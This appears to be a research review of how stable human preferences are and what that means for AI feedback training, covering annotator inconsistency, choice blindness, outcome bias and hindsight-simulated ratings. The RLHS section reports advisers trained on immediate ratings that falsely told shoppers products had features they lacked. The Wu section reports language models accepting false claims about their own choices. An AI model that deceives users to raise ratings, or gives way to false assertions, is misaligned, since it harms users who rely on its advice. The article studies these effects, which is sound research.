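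The researchers measured model stability, their term for the agreement between a person's session models, corrected for chance. It declined only slightly as the time between sessions grew (correlation -0.12). If people were steadily changing their views, the differences should accumulate with time, while random variation should be about as large after two days as after eight. The weak trend suggests that gradual change accounts for a small part of the variation over such a short period.

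Keswani and colleagues then divided participants at the median on both measures. The largest groups were the 147 people who were stable on both and the 153 who were unstable on both. "Unstable" here only means less stable than the typical participant. Two patterns emerged:

- People with stable answers tended to simplify their rules. They relied on fewer features as the sessions went on and gave more weight to the one that mattered most to them.
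- People who were unstable on both measures kept using many features, and the weight they gave to each one shifted considerably between sessions. They may have judged each case afresh, or some of their answers may have been close to random.

The choices alone don't show why either pattern occurs. Someone who starts to decide by life expectancy alone may have worked out what they care about, or may be tired of reading eight lines about each patient. Developers would probably want to follow the change in the first case and ignore it in the second, but they would need to know people's reasons.

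Interviews with 20 members of the public about kidney decisions offer some of those reasons. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports that four of them changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant while explaining their views. One had dismissed the number of hours a patient could work, then used it as a sign of how good the patient's life would be after the transplant. Six lacked confidence in some of their judgments, and several wanted information that the descriptions left out. If people fill in the missing details differently on different days, their answers will change even though their values haven't.

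These changes limit how well an AI system can imitate a person. When Keswani and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry neural network on each participant's choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. For the unstable group, the error rate also tended to rise as more questions passed after training. Some of this error is unavoidable, because even a perfect model of someone who chooses A 85% of the time would be wrong 15% of the time.

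In both studies, laypeople made hypothetical decisions that affected no one. Doctors or kidney patients might answer more consistently. But the people who completed several sessions were probably more conscientious than those who dropped out, so instability could be higher among everyone who started.

### Repeated ratings of chatbot replies

There is less evidence on repeated judgments of AI output, since developers rarely ask an annotator about the same reply twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which ten people compared pairs of chatbot replies and compared them again three days later. They preferred the same reply both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, and in 58.6% (17 of 29) of those where they had first called one reply only "slightly better." If every comparison were equally hard, people who pick their favorite 80% of the time would make the same choice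 twice 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. This conversion is rough, because participants could also answer "about the same."

Annotators can be much more consistent when they aren't asked what they prefer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI answers were, and their ratings stayed highly stable when they saw the same pair again in reverse order after a long delay.

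Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for cases in which one annotator had happened to rate two very similar items. In PRISM, people score a chatbot's replies during a conversation. In PluriHarms, 100 people rate how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100. The researchers called a pair of ratings inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The median annotator's inconsistency rate was 56% in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms. The PRISM rate depends heavily on which pairs are counted, and it is about 55% in a much wider pool in the paper's appendix.

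Some PRISM annotators had scored exactly the same reply to the same prompt from the same model more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues took the 44 cases in which the scores differed by 15 points or more and sorted them into four categories:

| Category | Cases | Example, with one person's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
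| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 |

The neutral reply about Kanye West could seem balanced one day and evasive another, so the researchers classed its scores as a constructed preference. A reply that only repeats the question clearly fails, so a score of 47 suggests that the person misread it or misunderstood the task.

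The table classes 57% of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, but this figure does not apply to AI feedback in general because all 44 were in the sample for having conflicting scores. The researchers say that they cannot estimate how common each category is among consistent answers. They also judged for themselves whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, which almost guaranteed that all 18 conflicts over greetings and similar exchanges would count as non-attitudes.

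The paper's main concern is value judgments, but all its non-attitudes came from small talk and factual questions. None of the 18 conflicts over matters of opinion, contested values or creative tasks was a non-attitude. The researchers also matched the prompt, reply and model but not the rest of the conversation, which could have given someone a reason to score the same reply differently.

Ghafouri and colleagues reject inattention as a full explanation, because the inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and vary with the prompt's wording and subject. But attention checks are better at catching people who never read the questions than people whose attention lapses occasionally. A careless movement of the slider could explain a score of 10 for a friendly greeting at least as well as the annotator's lack of an attitude could.

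### What averaging removes and what it leaves

AI developers don't need every annotator to be consistent if they can average over many of them, because a group's average preference can be very stable even if its members waver. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), for example, annotators compared different ways of placing advertisements in chatbot replies. The researchers repeatedly split the judgments into random halves and estimated the group's preferences from each half. The reliability of these estimates was 0.975 when the advertisements were labeled and 0.966 when they weren't, where 1 would be perfect.

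But both halves answered the same question in the same interface, so anything in the question that pushed everyone in one direction would have affected both equally, and the reliability would still have been high.

PluriHarms contains an example of each kind of error. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts that, in their judgment, made the same request in different words. For two questions about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of annotators rated the two wordings more than 30 points apart, but their differences canceled out, and the averages were almost identical at 48.2 and 49.3. For two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% of annotators differed by that much, including one who rated the first wording 100 and the second 0, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Having more annotators would make the estimate of that 15-point gap more precise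 but wouldn't remove the gap.

Averaging also fails if inconsistent annotators lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts an average of 13.2 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. They conclude that inconsistency makes harm ratings more permissive. They also simulated five-annotator panels that decided by majority whether a prompt was harmful, and report that removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

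For both results, the researchers grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. This measure doesn't use repeated questions. A person who gives every self-harm prompt a similar score looks more consistent than someone who carefully separates mild requests from serious ones. The permissive annotators may therefore have been erratic, or they may have made finer distinctions.

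The 13.2 points are the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much. In the appendix, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent annotators judged, and 11 changed when only the less consistent ones did. A changed verdict isn't necessarily a better one, and the researchers leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators improves a reward model. If the permissive annotators held a different view of harm, dropping them would remove that view from the data. Boerstler and colleagues raise a similar concern about averaging, which can dilute minority opinions and is of little use for a tool meant to follow one person's values.

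A more technical defense is to improve the noise model by extending the Bradley-Terry formula with a reliability parameter for each annotator, or with effects for particular items, so that erratic answers count for less. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such extensions could account for many inconsistencies. But they object that one noise parameter can't separate non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which are still informative as long as the wording stays fixed.

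Their objection is strong for the reactor prompts but much weaker for someone who picks A 85% of the time, because the Bradley-Terry formula describes exactly that kind of variation. In either case, developers need data with repeated questions, and most widely used preference datasets have too few to show how consistent each annotator is. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5% of the items in a \$5,000 annotation project would add only \$250.

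### Defending a choice one did not make

Researchers have also tested preferences by misreporting them to the people who expressed them. In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two faces they preferred, then secretly swapped the faces and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed, confident reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. The researchers called this choice blindness. In a later experiment on moral attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the changes.

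In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) applied the method to AI feedback. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. After some of the choices, a new page showed one reply, labeled as the one they had chosen, and asked them to justify their choice. Four times per person, the page showed the reply they had rejected. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected.

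It is tempting to infer that the original choices meant nothing, but the written justifications suggest otherwise. Wu had language models classify them without knowing which swaps had been detected, and then checked the results:

| Justification | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 9.0% |
| Described the reply the person had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped reply | 21.0% |
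| Too vague to match either reply | 35.5% |

In about a third of cases, people defended the reply they had originally chosen while a different one was on the screen, evidently because they remembered something they liked about it. One participant praised the detail about what Columbus wanted to do, which appeared only in the original choice. The clearest cases of choice blindness are the 21% in which people found merits in the reply they had rejected.

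People may not object to a swap because they had no real preference, because they forgot which text they had preferred, or because they noticed something odd but trusted the website. Nine participants who never objected during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Swaps were also easy to miss because the replies were short and unfamiliar, some could be very similar to each other, and the page showed only one of them. Wu would have had to offer the same pairs again to find out whether the original choices were stable, which the paper leaves for future work.

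The experiment shows that a fluent explanation is poor evidence that a person made the choice they are explaining. That matters for developers who collect written reasons to check their labels. Wu also argues that privately noticing a swap makes no difference, because annotation platforms record only labels, and an annotator who says nothing leaves the wrong label in place. But ordinary platforms store the first click without swapping it, and participants in this experiment made their first click before anyone misled them.

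Choice blindness can also change later preferences. Wu cites experiments in which false feedback about which faces people had chosen influenced their later choices, and others in which secretly reversing people's answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote. The only new information these people received was a false report of their own answers. As in the anchoring experiments, they seem to have adjusted later answers to fit what they believed they had answered before.

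Replacing the annotators with language models doesn't reliably solve the problem. Wu asked 15 models to pick the better reply, then calmly told them they had picked the other one. Nine models almost always corrected the false claim when their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When only their choice remained, one of those nine, DeepSeek-R1, accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. When models were told their actual choice but urged to reconsider it, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

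### How many wrong labels a reward model tolerates

Wu tested how unreliable labels affect training by reversing a random share of 160,800 human comparisons published by Anthropic, then training reward models of two sizes on the data. With 30% of the labels reversed, the smaller model still matched more than 61% of the human choices in a separate test set, only 4.5 percentage points less than with none reversed. But the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected replies shrank much faster. For the smaller model, it halved when about 16% of the labels were reversed, and for the larger one, at 33%.

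The Bradley-Terry formula explains most of this pattern. If a fraction $s$ of labels is reversed at random, a reply that people prefer with probability $P$ will win in the data with probability

$$P' = (1-s)P + s(1-P).$$

With $P$ = 0.85 and $s$ = 0.2, $P'$ is 0.71, and the gap in scores falls from 1.73 to 0.90, but the preferred reply still scores higher. Random errors make a preference look weaker, but they don't reverse it unless they affect more than half of the labels. This supports the view that developers can tolerate a lot of random inconsistency if they have enough data.

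However, developers may not notice when a reward model has been trained on too many reversed labels. Wu generated 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, had reward models trained on partly reversed labels pick the best reply, and graded the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. As the share of reversed labels increased, the benefit of choosing among many replies shrank, and at 50%, where the labels contain no information, it vanished. Yet even the model trained on those labels gave its own picks higher and higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

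Errors that aren't random can do more damage. In another version, Wu reversed the labels for the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, which nearly destroyed what the reward models had learned. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Wu considers the first case more realistic because people are least sure when the scores are close. But an annotator with a weak preference, or none, would reverse at most about half of those labels, not all of them. The experiment is a better model of a question whose wording pushes people toward the wrong answer whenever they are unsure.

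Developers could leave out the close calls, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did when it tested its models only on comparisons in which people had called one reply "much better." But close calls contain the most information about how a person trades one consideration against another. Boerstler and colleagues point out that learning where a person draws the line requires asking about cases near it, where the answer is most likely to change when the question is repeated.

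## Experiments outside AI that show people outcomes before they choose

People change some of their answers even without seeing an outcome, so the most useful experiments compare people who see one with a group that doesn't. Researchers in medicine, finance and psychology have shown people a film of one patient, a graph of many possible returns, a virtual scene, or the result of a decision someone had already made.

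### A two-minute film of advanced dementia

Doctors sometimes ask older patients what care they would want if they developed advanced dementia, because people who have it can rarely take part in the decision. Patients usually have to imagine the condition from a description. *Video decision support tool for advance care planning in dementia* (Volandes, Paasche-Orlow and colleagues, 2009) tested whether a film would change their answers.

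Researchers recruited 200 people aged 65 or over at four clinics in the Boston area. An interviewer read everyone the same description of advanced dementia, which said that it is incurable and that people who have it can't communicate understandably, walk without help or feed themselves. Then 94 of the participants, chosen at random, watched a two-minute video of a woman with the disease. She does not respond to attempts at conversation, is pushed in a wheelchair and is fed pureed food.

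Participants then chose one of three goals for their own care. Life-prolonging care included resuscitation and intensive care. Limited care ruled those out but allowed hospital admission and antibiotics, and comfort care aimed only to relieve symptoms. Six weeks later, a researcher reached 89% of each group by telephone and asked them to choose again.

| | Description only | Description and video |
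|---|---|---|
| Comfort care | 64% | 86% |
| Limited care | 19% | 9% |
| Life-prolonging care | 14% | 4% |
| Uncertain | 3% | 1% |
| Changed their answer within six weeks | 29% | 6% |

The last row partly reflects how many people in each group agreed with one another. If everyone had answered at random both times, in the proportions shown in the table, 53% of the first group and 25% of the second would have changed their answer. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for this (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was still much higher with the video, at 0.79 compared with 0.35.

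Volandes and colleagues think the more stable answers reflect patients' values more accurately. The follow-up makes it unlikely that the film produced only a brief emotional reaction, but patients would also give stable answers if the film had lastingly persuaded them.

The video group learned more about the disease. Scores on a five-question test, taken before and after the description, rose by 2.4 points with the video and 1.5 without it. The spoken description had already covered most of the answers, so the video apparently helped people take in facts they had just heard. People with better health literacy were also more likely to choose comfort care, which fits the idea that understanding the disease leads people to that choice.

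The trial can't show whether the video affected choices only by changing beliefs, because the researchers did not report whether people who scored five out of five without the video chose comfort care as often as those who scored five with it. If the two groups chose it equally often, changed beliefs could account for the result. If the group without the video chose it less often, the video probably also changed how bad the condition seemed or how much people thought about it.

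The main objection is that a video can persuade people through what it includes. Volandes and colleagues acknowledge that videos can be manipulated to favor a particular perspective, and that they used a single film of one white woman. As precautions, they had ten geriatricians and neurologists review the content, and they filmed the woman without prompts or stage directions. But the lead researcher shot and edited the film, helped conduct the interviews and made the follow-up calls, knowing which group each person was in.

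The scenes were chosen to show what the woman could no longer do. Equally real footage of her enjoying music for two minutes might have led viewers to different choices. The film also shows the disease but not the treatments, so viewers could not learn from it what resuscitation is like for such a patient or how often it works. Randomly assigning people to films of different patients and moments would show how much the selection affects their choices.

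Later work has tested videos on people closer to the decision. *Association of Communication Interventions to Discuss Code Status With Patient Decisions*, a 2019 meta-analysis, includes a trial by El-Jawahri and colleagues of 246 hospital patients who already had advanced heart failure. Half heard a description of the possible goals of care. The other half also watched a six-minute video and received a planning checklist. In the video group, 68% said they would forgo resuscitation, compared with 35% of the other group. The video group also scored higher on a knowledge test (4.1 compared with 3.0). The checklist may have contributed to both differences.

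Video is now the most common technology in digital aids for decisions about end-of-life dementia care, according to *Digital Decision Aids to Support Decision-Making in Palliative and End-of-Life Dementia Care*, a 2025 systematic review. The videos it covers deal with the disease and also with treatments such as resuscitation, which fills one gap in the original film.

### Investment returns over one year and over thirty

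A graph can show investors a range of outcomes, but its designer has to decide what counts as an outcome. The economist Richard Thaler explained why this matters in a talk published in the Society of Actuaries' *Psychology of Investing* (1999). He described how the economist Paul Samuelson offered a colleague a coin flip that would win him \$200 or lose him \$100. The colleague refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would gladly take 100 such bets.

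Thaler supposes that each dollar lost hurts 2.5 times as much as a dollar gained pleases, a tendency called loss aversion. One flip is then worth

$$\tfrac12(200) - \tfrac12(2.5 \times 100) = -25,$$

so the colleague refuses it. Two flips judged by their combined result are worth

$$\tfrac14(400) + \tfrac12(100) - \tfrac14(2.5 \times 200) = +25,$$

so he accepts them. Half the time he wins one flip and loses the other, and the loss disappears into an overall gain of \$100. Over 100 flips, the chance of losing money overall is less than 1 in 2,000. But if he had to watch each flip and judge it separately, he would dislike every one of them.

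Samuelson proved that it is inconsistent to accept a series of 100 bets if you would refuse a single one at every level of wealth you might reach during the series. Someone with these preferences should refuse the 100th bet. That makes the 99th the last one he might accept, so he should refuse that too, and so on back to the first.

Benartzi and Thaler (1999), in *Risk Aversion or Myopia?*, found that many people who turned down a series of bets accepted it once they saw the distribution of final results. In their work on retirement savings, workers who saw a distribution of long-term stock returns invested more in stocks than workers who saw one-year returns. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *Does Aggregated Returns Disclosure Increase Portfolio Risk-Taking?*, report that the difference was 19 to 41 percentage points and that the long-term returns were simulated over 30 years.

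In Thaler's explanation, the graph shifts the workers' attention from the losses along the way to the final total, without necessarily changing their beliefs. But people are also bad at estimating the final total. In *Investment decisions and time horizon*, business students estimated the results of playing a gamble 5 or 50 times. They made systematic mistakes, including overestimating the chance of a loss, and the more likely they thought a loss was, the riskier the gamble seemed to them. For such people, an accurate graph would correct a false belief. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to ask people to estimate the chance of a loss before showing them the graph.

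Beliefs are easier to isolate when a question has a correct answer. In 2011, Robin Hogarth and Emre Soyer reported that even people with little statistical training solved probability problems accurately after watching simulated outcomes one after another. The participants learned something about the odds, but knowing the odds doesn't determine how much risk a person should take.

Beshears and colleagues tested return graphs under more realistic conditions. They gave each of 597 American adults \$325 to divide among four real mutual funds, and a year later paid them what the investments were worth. Some participants saw no graph, while others saw a graph of returns from 1971 to 2007, either for single years or as annual averages over five-year periods. Seeing either graph raised the share invested in stocks by roughly 10 percentage points, and most of that increase lasted until the end of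 the year. The researchers think some people hadn't known how well stocks had done in the past, so the effect probably came from a change in beliefs.

The choice of graph didn't significantly change the total people put into stocks, but it changed which stocks they chose. Compared with the one-year graph, the five-year graph raised the share in US stocks by 4.2 percentage points and lowered the share in international stocks by 6.3 points. The likely reason is that international stocks had a few years of very high returns. Their best result was twice the best US result in the one-year graph, but only 1.2 times as high in the five-year graph. Loss aversion doesn't explain the shift, because both kinds of stock looked relatively better in the five-year graph when the researchers applied standard formulas for it.

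Both graphs were accurate and came from the same 37 years of data. There is a good argument for showing long-term returns to someone who won't touch the money for 30 years, because those are the outcomes that person will face. Someone who may need the money next year has more reason to look at single-year returns. A designer can still steer people with an accurate display by picking the period that leads them to the choice the designer prefers.

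Seeing more outcomes doesn't always help investors. *The Effect of Myopia and Loss Aversion on Risk Taking* (Thaler et al., 1997) reports an experiment in which investors learned about returns from experience. Those who got the most frequent feedback had the most information but also saw the most losses, and they took the least risk and earned the least money.

That result may not extend to ordinary investing. Beshears and colleagues paid half their participants to check their returns every week and the other half every six months, and both groups chose the same share of stocks at the start. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers reproduced the effect of frequent feedback in a one-hour session with an extreme gamble, which had a one-in-three chance of gaining 250% and otherwise lost the whole stake. The effect disappeared when they cut the gains and losses to a tenth of that size, and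 also when they spread the results over three weeks. Outcomes that people see within minutes of choosing may therefore influence them more than the same outcomes would in everyday life.

### Virtual landscapes and a virtual footbridge

Virtual reality lets people look around a possible outcome instead of reading about it. In 2009, Ian Bateman and colleagues studied how people value changes in land use, showing some participants the changes as numbers and others as virtual views of the landscape. People usually want more money to accept a loss than they would pay for an equal gain. This gap was smaller among those who saw the views, and their choices varied less.

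The researchers suggested that people found the views easier to evaluate than the numbers, and so relied less on a general dislike of losses. If so, the views improved people's understanding without changing what they valued. But a view shows scenery much better than it shows features such as groundwater quality. People might also have become more consistent because they were all paying attention to how the land looked, and a smaller gap alone can't rule that out.

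The largest differences come from a moral dilemma. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people who read this disapprove of pushing him. In *Virtual Morality*, Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016) had 20 students read the dilemma and another 20 experience it in virtual reality. The second group stood on the bridge with the man in front of them, heard the workers shout for help, and had ten seconds to push him with a joystick or do nothing. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 60 members of the public.

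| | Students | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Read the text and called pushing morally acceptable | 20% | 10% |
| Read the text and said they would push | 10% | 10% |
| Pushed the man in virtual reality | 70% | 63% |

The joystick doesn't seem to explain the difference. In a separate test, people who answered written dilemmas with a joystick responded much like people who used a keyboard. Emotional arousal doesn't explain it well either. Heart rates rose by about five beats per minute during the virtual dilemma, but people whose heart rates rose more were no more or less likely to push.

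Francis and colleagues suggest that seeing the five workers made the result of doing nothing seem worse. Both groups knew how many people would die either way, so this explanation is mainly about attention. But the groups differed in other ways too. A voice in the virtual scene told participants that they could save the workers by pushing the man, and to "do it now" if they were going to. Readers got no such prompt, and they also answered nine other dilemmas. People in the headset knew that nobody would be hurt, whereas readers had to say what they would do to a real man.

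In the public sample, the people in virtual reality had scored higher on a psychopathy questionnaire beforehand (37.1 compared with 30.6 on its main scale). Random assignment evidently produced rather different groups, although these scores did not predict who pushed.

The experiment also compares an action with a judgment. The people in the headset did not say whether pushing was morally acceptable, and some may have pushed while believing it was wrong. The results therefore don't show that seeing the scene changed anyone's moral views. To test that, researchers could let people look around the virtual bridge and then ask them the same written question as everyone else.

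Virtual reality makes less difference in a related dilemma, in which a person can pull a switch to divert the trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a 2025 review, describes a study of 119 people who faced this dilemma in virtual reality, about half of them without a description beforehand. Overall, 81.5% chose to save the five, and the description made no significant difference. Most people who only read about the switch also approve of pulling it.

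### Judging a decision by how it turned out

The experiments so far showed people what might happen before they made a choice. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, instead told 20 students how medical decisions had turned out and asked them to judge those decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man has a painful heart condition. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decides to operate.

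Students rated the thinking behind the decision from -3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and -0.05 when the man died, although the doctor knew the same facts in both cases. Across the matched cases, students rated the decision higher after a success 44% of the time and higher after a failure 9% of the time. Many of the equal ratings came from students who remembered their earlier rating and repeated it.

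The researchers asked eight of the students whether they should have taken the outcome into account, and seven said no. Those seven showed the bias anyway, as did all four who believed they had ignored the outcome. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people online. This time nobody saw the same decision with both outcomes, and outcomes again affected the ratings.

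Medical cases leave room for doubt about what the doctor knew, so Baron and Hershey also used gambles. In one, a man chooses between a certain \$200 and an 80% chance of \$300. On a scale from -30 to 30, students rated his decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and -6.5 if he lost. The gamble's outcome also affected their ratings when he took the \$200. They rated that decision 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

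Because students knew the probabilities in advance, this design is better than most at ruling out a change in beliefs as the explanation. Baron and Hershey also tested whether attention was responsible by asking students how important various arguments were, such as the risk of dying in surgery. When a doctor had chosen to operate, students gave relatively more weight to the arguments against operating if the patient had died. This pattern did not appear when the patient had made the decision or when the case concerned a medical test, but the outcome still affected how students rated those decisions. Attention therefore explains only part of the bias. Some students seemed to think that good luck was a lasting trait of the decision maker.

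Hindsight bias is a related error in people's beliefs about how likely an outcome was. In 1975, Baruch Fischhoff told people how a series of events had ended and asked them to estimate the probability that others, not knowing the ending, would have assigned to it. Their estimates were higher than the probabilities that uninformed people actually gave. Someone who learns that a patient died may therefore overestimate how predictable the death was and also blame the doctor, even if the risk was worth taking.

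### A range beforehand or one result afterwards

Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments illustrates that an outcome can still be useful evidence. They asked 111 students to imagine a classmate choosing between two decks of cards for them both. A red card would win each of them \$20, and a black card would win nothing. One deck was ordinary, with half its cards red, and the other was a "mystery deck" with an unknown mix. In one version, the classmate drew from the mystery deck, won, switched to the ordinary deck and won again. In another, the classmate made the same choices and lost both times.

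The losing classmate made the better decisions. If every mix of cards in the mystery deck is equally likely at first, drawing one red card raises the chance that the next card from that deck is red to two in three, so switching to the ordinary deck is a mistake. Drawing one black card lowers that chance to one in three, so switching is right. Yet 13 students became more willing to let the winning classmate choose for them again, and 1 became less willing. For the losing classmate, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

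The first card was valuable evidence about the mystery deck, which the students could have used to judge the second choice. They already knew the mix of the ordinary deck, so they would have learned nothing from a card drawn from it. A single result is therefore useful when the odds are unknown and more choices of the same kind will follow. Baron and Hershey add that a bad result can be reasonable evidence of a bad decision when nobody knows what the decision maker knew. People who rate an AI system's advice after seeing how it turned out will often be in that position.

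Showing a fair range of outcomes before the choice avoids much of this difficulty, because everyone has the same evidence.

If each person instead saw one randomly chosen result of the heart operation, whether the group reached the wrong judgment would depend on the question. If people rated how good the result was, the average rating would count deaths in the right proportion. But if they voted on whether operating had been the right decision, and judged only by the result they saw, a majority would approve even if the operation killed 40% of patients.

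People may not use the odds well even when they are shown fairly. Lewis and Simmons (2020), in *Prospective Outcome Bias*, found that people are more motivated to improve their chances of success when those chances are already high. Raising a chance from 10% to 20% adds as much as raising it from 80% to 90%, but a person with a 20% chance will probably still fail. They suggest that people judge the decision to improve their chances by the outcome they expect, and so undervalue an improvement when they will probably fail anyway.

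## Rating AI advice after seeing simulated outcomes

Someone who asks a chatbot which television to buy can rate the answer straight away, but can't tell whether it was good advice until the television arrives. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed postponing the rating until the user has seen a simulated outcome. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, works like this:

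1. A user, who may be a person or a language model playing one, asks an AI adviser for help.
2. The user acts on the advice, for example by buying a television.
3. A world model simulates what happens next, such as whether the television has the feature the user needed.
4. The user rates the advice, or compares it with another adviser's, after seeing the outcome.
5. The developer trains the adviser to give advice that gets better ratings.

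Ordinary RLHF relies on immediate feedback, without simulating outcomes. When the outcome is simulated, people don't have to wait for it or suffer real harm from bad advice.

### Why immediate ratings reward false hopes

A user who hasn't seen the outcome has to rate the advice by what they expect to happen. Liang and colleagues call this expected value the foresight value. The hindsight value is the expected value according to the world model instead. In simplified notation,

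$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(s \mid z)}\,[U(s,z)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim W(s)}\,[U(s,z)],$$

where $s$ stands for the facts, such as a television's real resolution, and $z$ for the user's state of mind after the conversation. $U(s,z)$ is how well things go for the user, given the facts and what someone in that state of mind would do. The facts come from the user's beliefs $b$ in the foresight value and from the world model $W$ in the hindsight value.

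The conversation affects both values by changing what the user does. It also affects the beliefs $b$, so an adviser can raise the foresight value just by making the user too optimistic. The conversation can't affect $W$ as long as the developer keeps it out of the world model's input.

The researchers tested the idea in a simulated shop. Each shopper chose among three items and needed a particular feature. The adviser had a table of every item's features, but shoppers had to ask about them. The researchers gave each decision a score, which they call true utility:

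- 0 if the shopper bought nothing
- -1 if the item didn't meet the requirement
- the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid, if the item did meet it

In one test case, the shopper needed a television with 8K resolution and none of the three had it. A shopper who believes the adviser would score as follows:

| Adviser's answer | Shopper's decision | Score the shopper expects | Actual score |
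|---|---|---|---|
| None has 8K (true) | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Two have 8K (false) | Buys the cheaper of the two | 1 | -1 |

The false answer gets higher ratings immediately, while the true one gets higher ratings in hindsight. Training on immediate ratings reinforces whatever answers raise expectations, so deception can arise without anyone intending it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once someone optimizes for it. In this test case, an adviser trained on immediate ratings gave the false answer, while one trained with hindsight gave the true one.

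In another case, the shopper again needed 8K and wanted the cheapest suitable television:

| Television | Price | Resolution | Score if bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | \$1,860 | 8K | 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77 |
| B | \$1,010 | Not specified | -1 |
| C | \$1,438 | 8K | 1 |

The adviser trained on immediate ratings first listed A and C as the 8K televisions but then recommended B as the cheapest 8K model, and the shopper bought it. The adviser trained with hindsight recommended C.

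The same pattern appeared across the simulated shop. With Llama-2-7B, a small language model, as the adviser, training on immediate ratings produced an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from -1 to 1, but an average true utility of -0.71. Training with hindsight produced lower satisfaction (0.41) and higher utility (0.18). Immediate ratings led to lower utility when the adviser kept generating new replies for a reward model to score (-0.71) than when it learned directly from a fixed set of comparisons (-0.51). That fits Goodhart's law, since the first method gives the adviser more chances to produce replies that exploit the ratings. Liang and colleagues also found that immediate ratings reduced utility in simulations of restaurant recommendations and course advice.

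### What 200 people thought before and after

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online for ten of the shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used an adviser trained on immediate ratings and ten used one trained with hindsight. Participants received a requirement, could ask about the feature and the price, and decided whether to buy. They rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement, and everyone rated their satisfaction again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

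| | Adviser trained on immediate ratings | Adviser trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | -0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with the two advisers until they saw the outcomes. Those who used the adviser trained on immediate ratings scored below 0 on average, which is worse than the score of 0 for buying nothing. Their immediate ratings had no detectable relationship to their scores. Among people who used the other adviser, those who gave higher immediate ratings tended to score higher.

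The experiment had no group that rated twice without learning the outcome. But people who used the hindsight-trained adviser also rated twice, and their average barely moved, so being asked again probably doesn't explain a drop of more than a point. In the group whose average dropped, the standard deviation rose from 0.94 to 1.55, which suggests that some people became very dissatisfied while others stayed content.

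Nonbuyers learned nothing new before their second rating, so someone who left because the adviser wrongly told them that nothing was suitable would never have discovered the error. In Delaney and colleagues' model of shopping, people likewise discover their mistakes only about the goods they buy.

### A corrected belief about an assigned requirement

The second ratings changed because people learned a fact. In the expected-value calculation, a misled buyer's probability that the television had 8K fell from nearly 1 to 0, but the value of 8K stayed fixed because the researchers had told participants to treat it as essential. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether seeing consequences changes what people care about.

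A real buyer might get the 8K television and find that they can't see the difference from a cheaper one. Requiring 8K would then have been a mistake, but the paper's rule would still give the purchase a perfect score if the price was right. To study whether people change their requirements after experience, researchers would have to let them set their own, use the product, and then say whether they would set the same ones again. Participants in the shopping study didn't receive a television or spend their own money on one, so they could learn only what the researchers told them.

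The evidence about beliefs is unusually clear, though. The second rating was better than the first because it was based on a true statement instead of a false one. The adviser also already had the correct information, so a bad purchase was good evidence of bad advice. A bad outcome is much weaker evidence of bad medical or financial advice, because good advice in those fields can turn out badly by chance, and hindsight ratings would be open to outcome bias.

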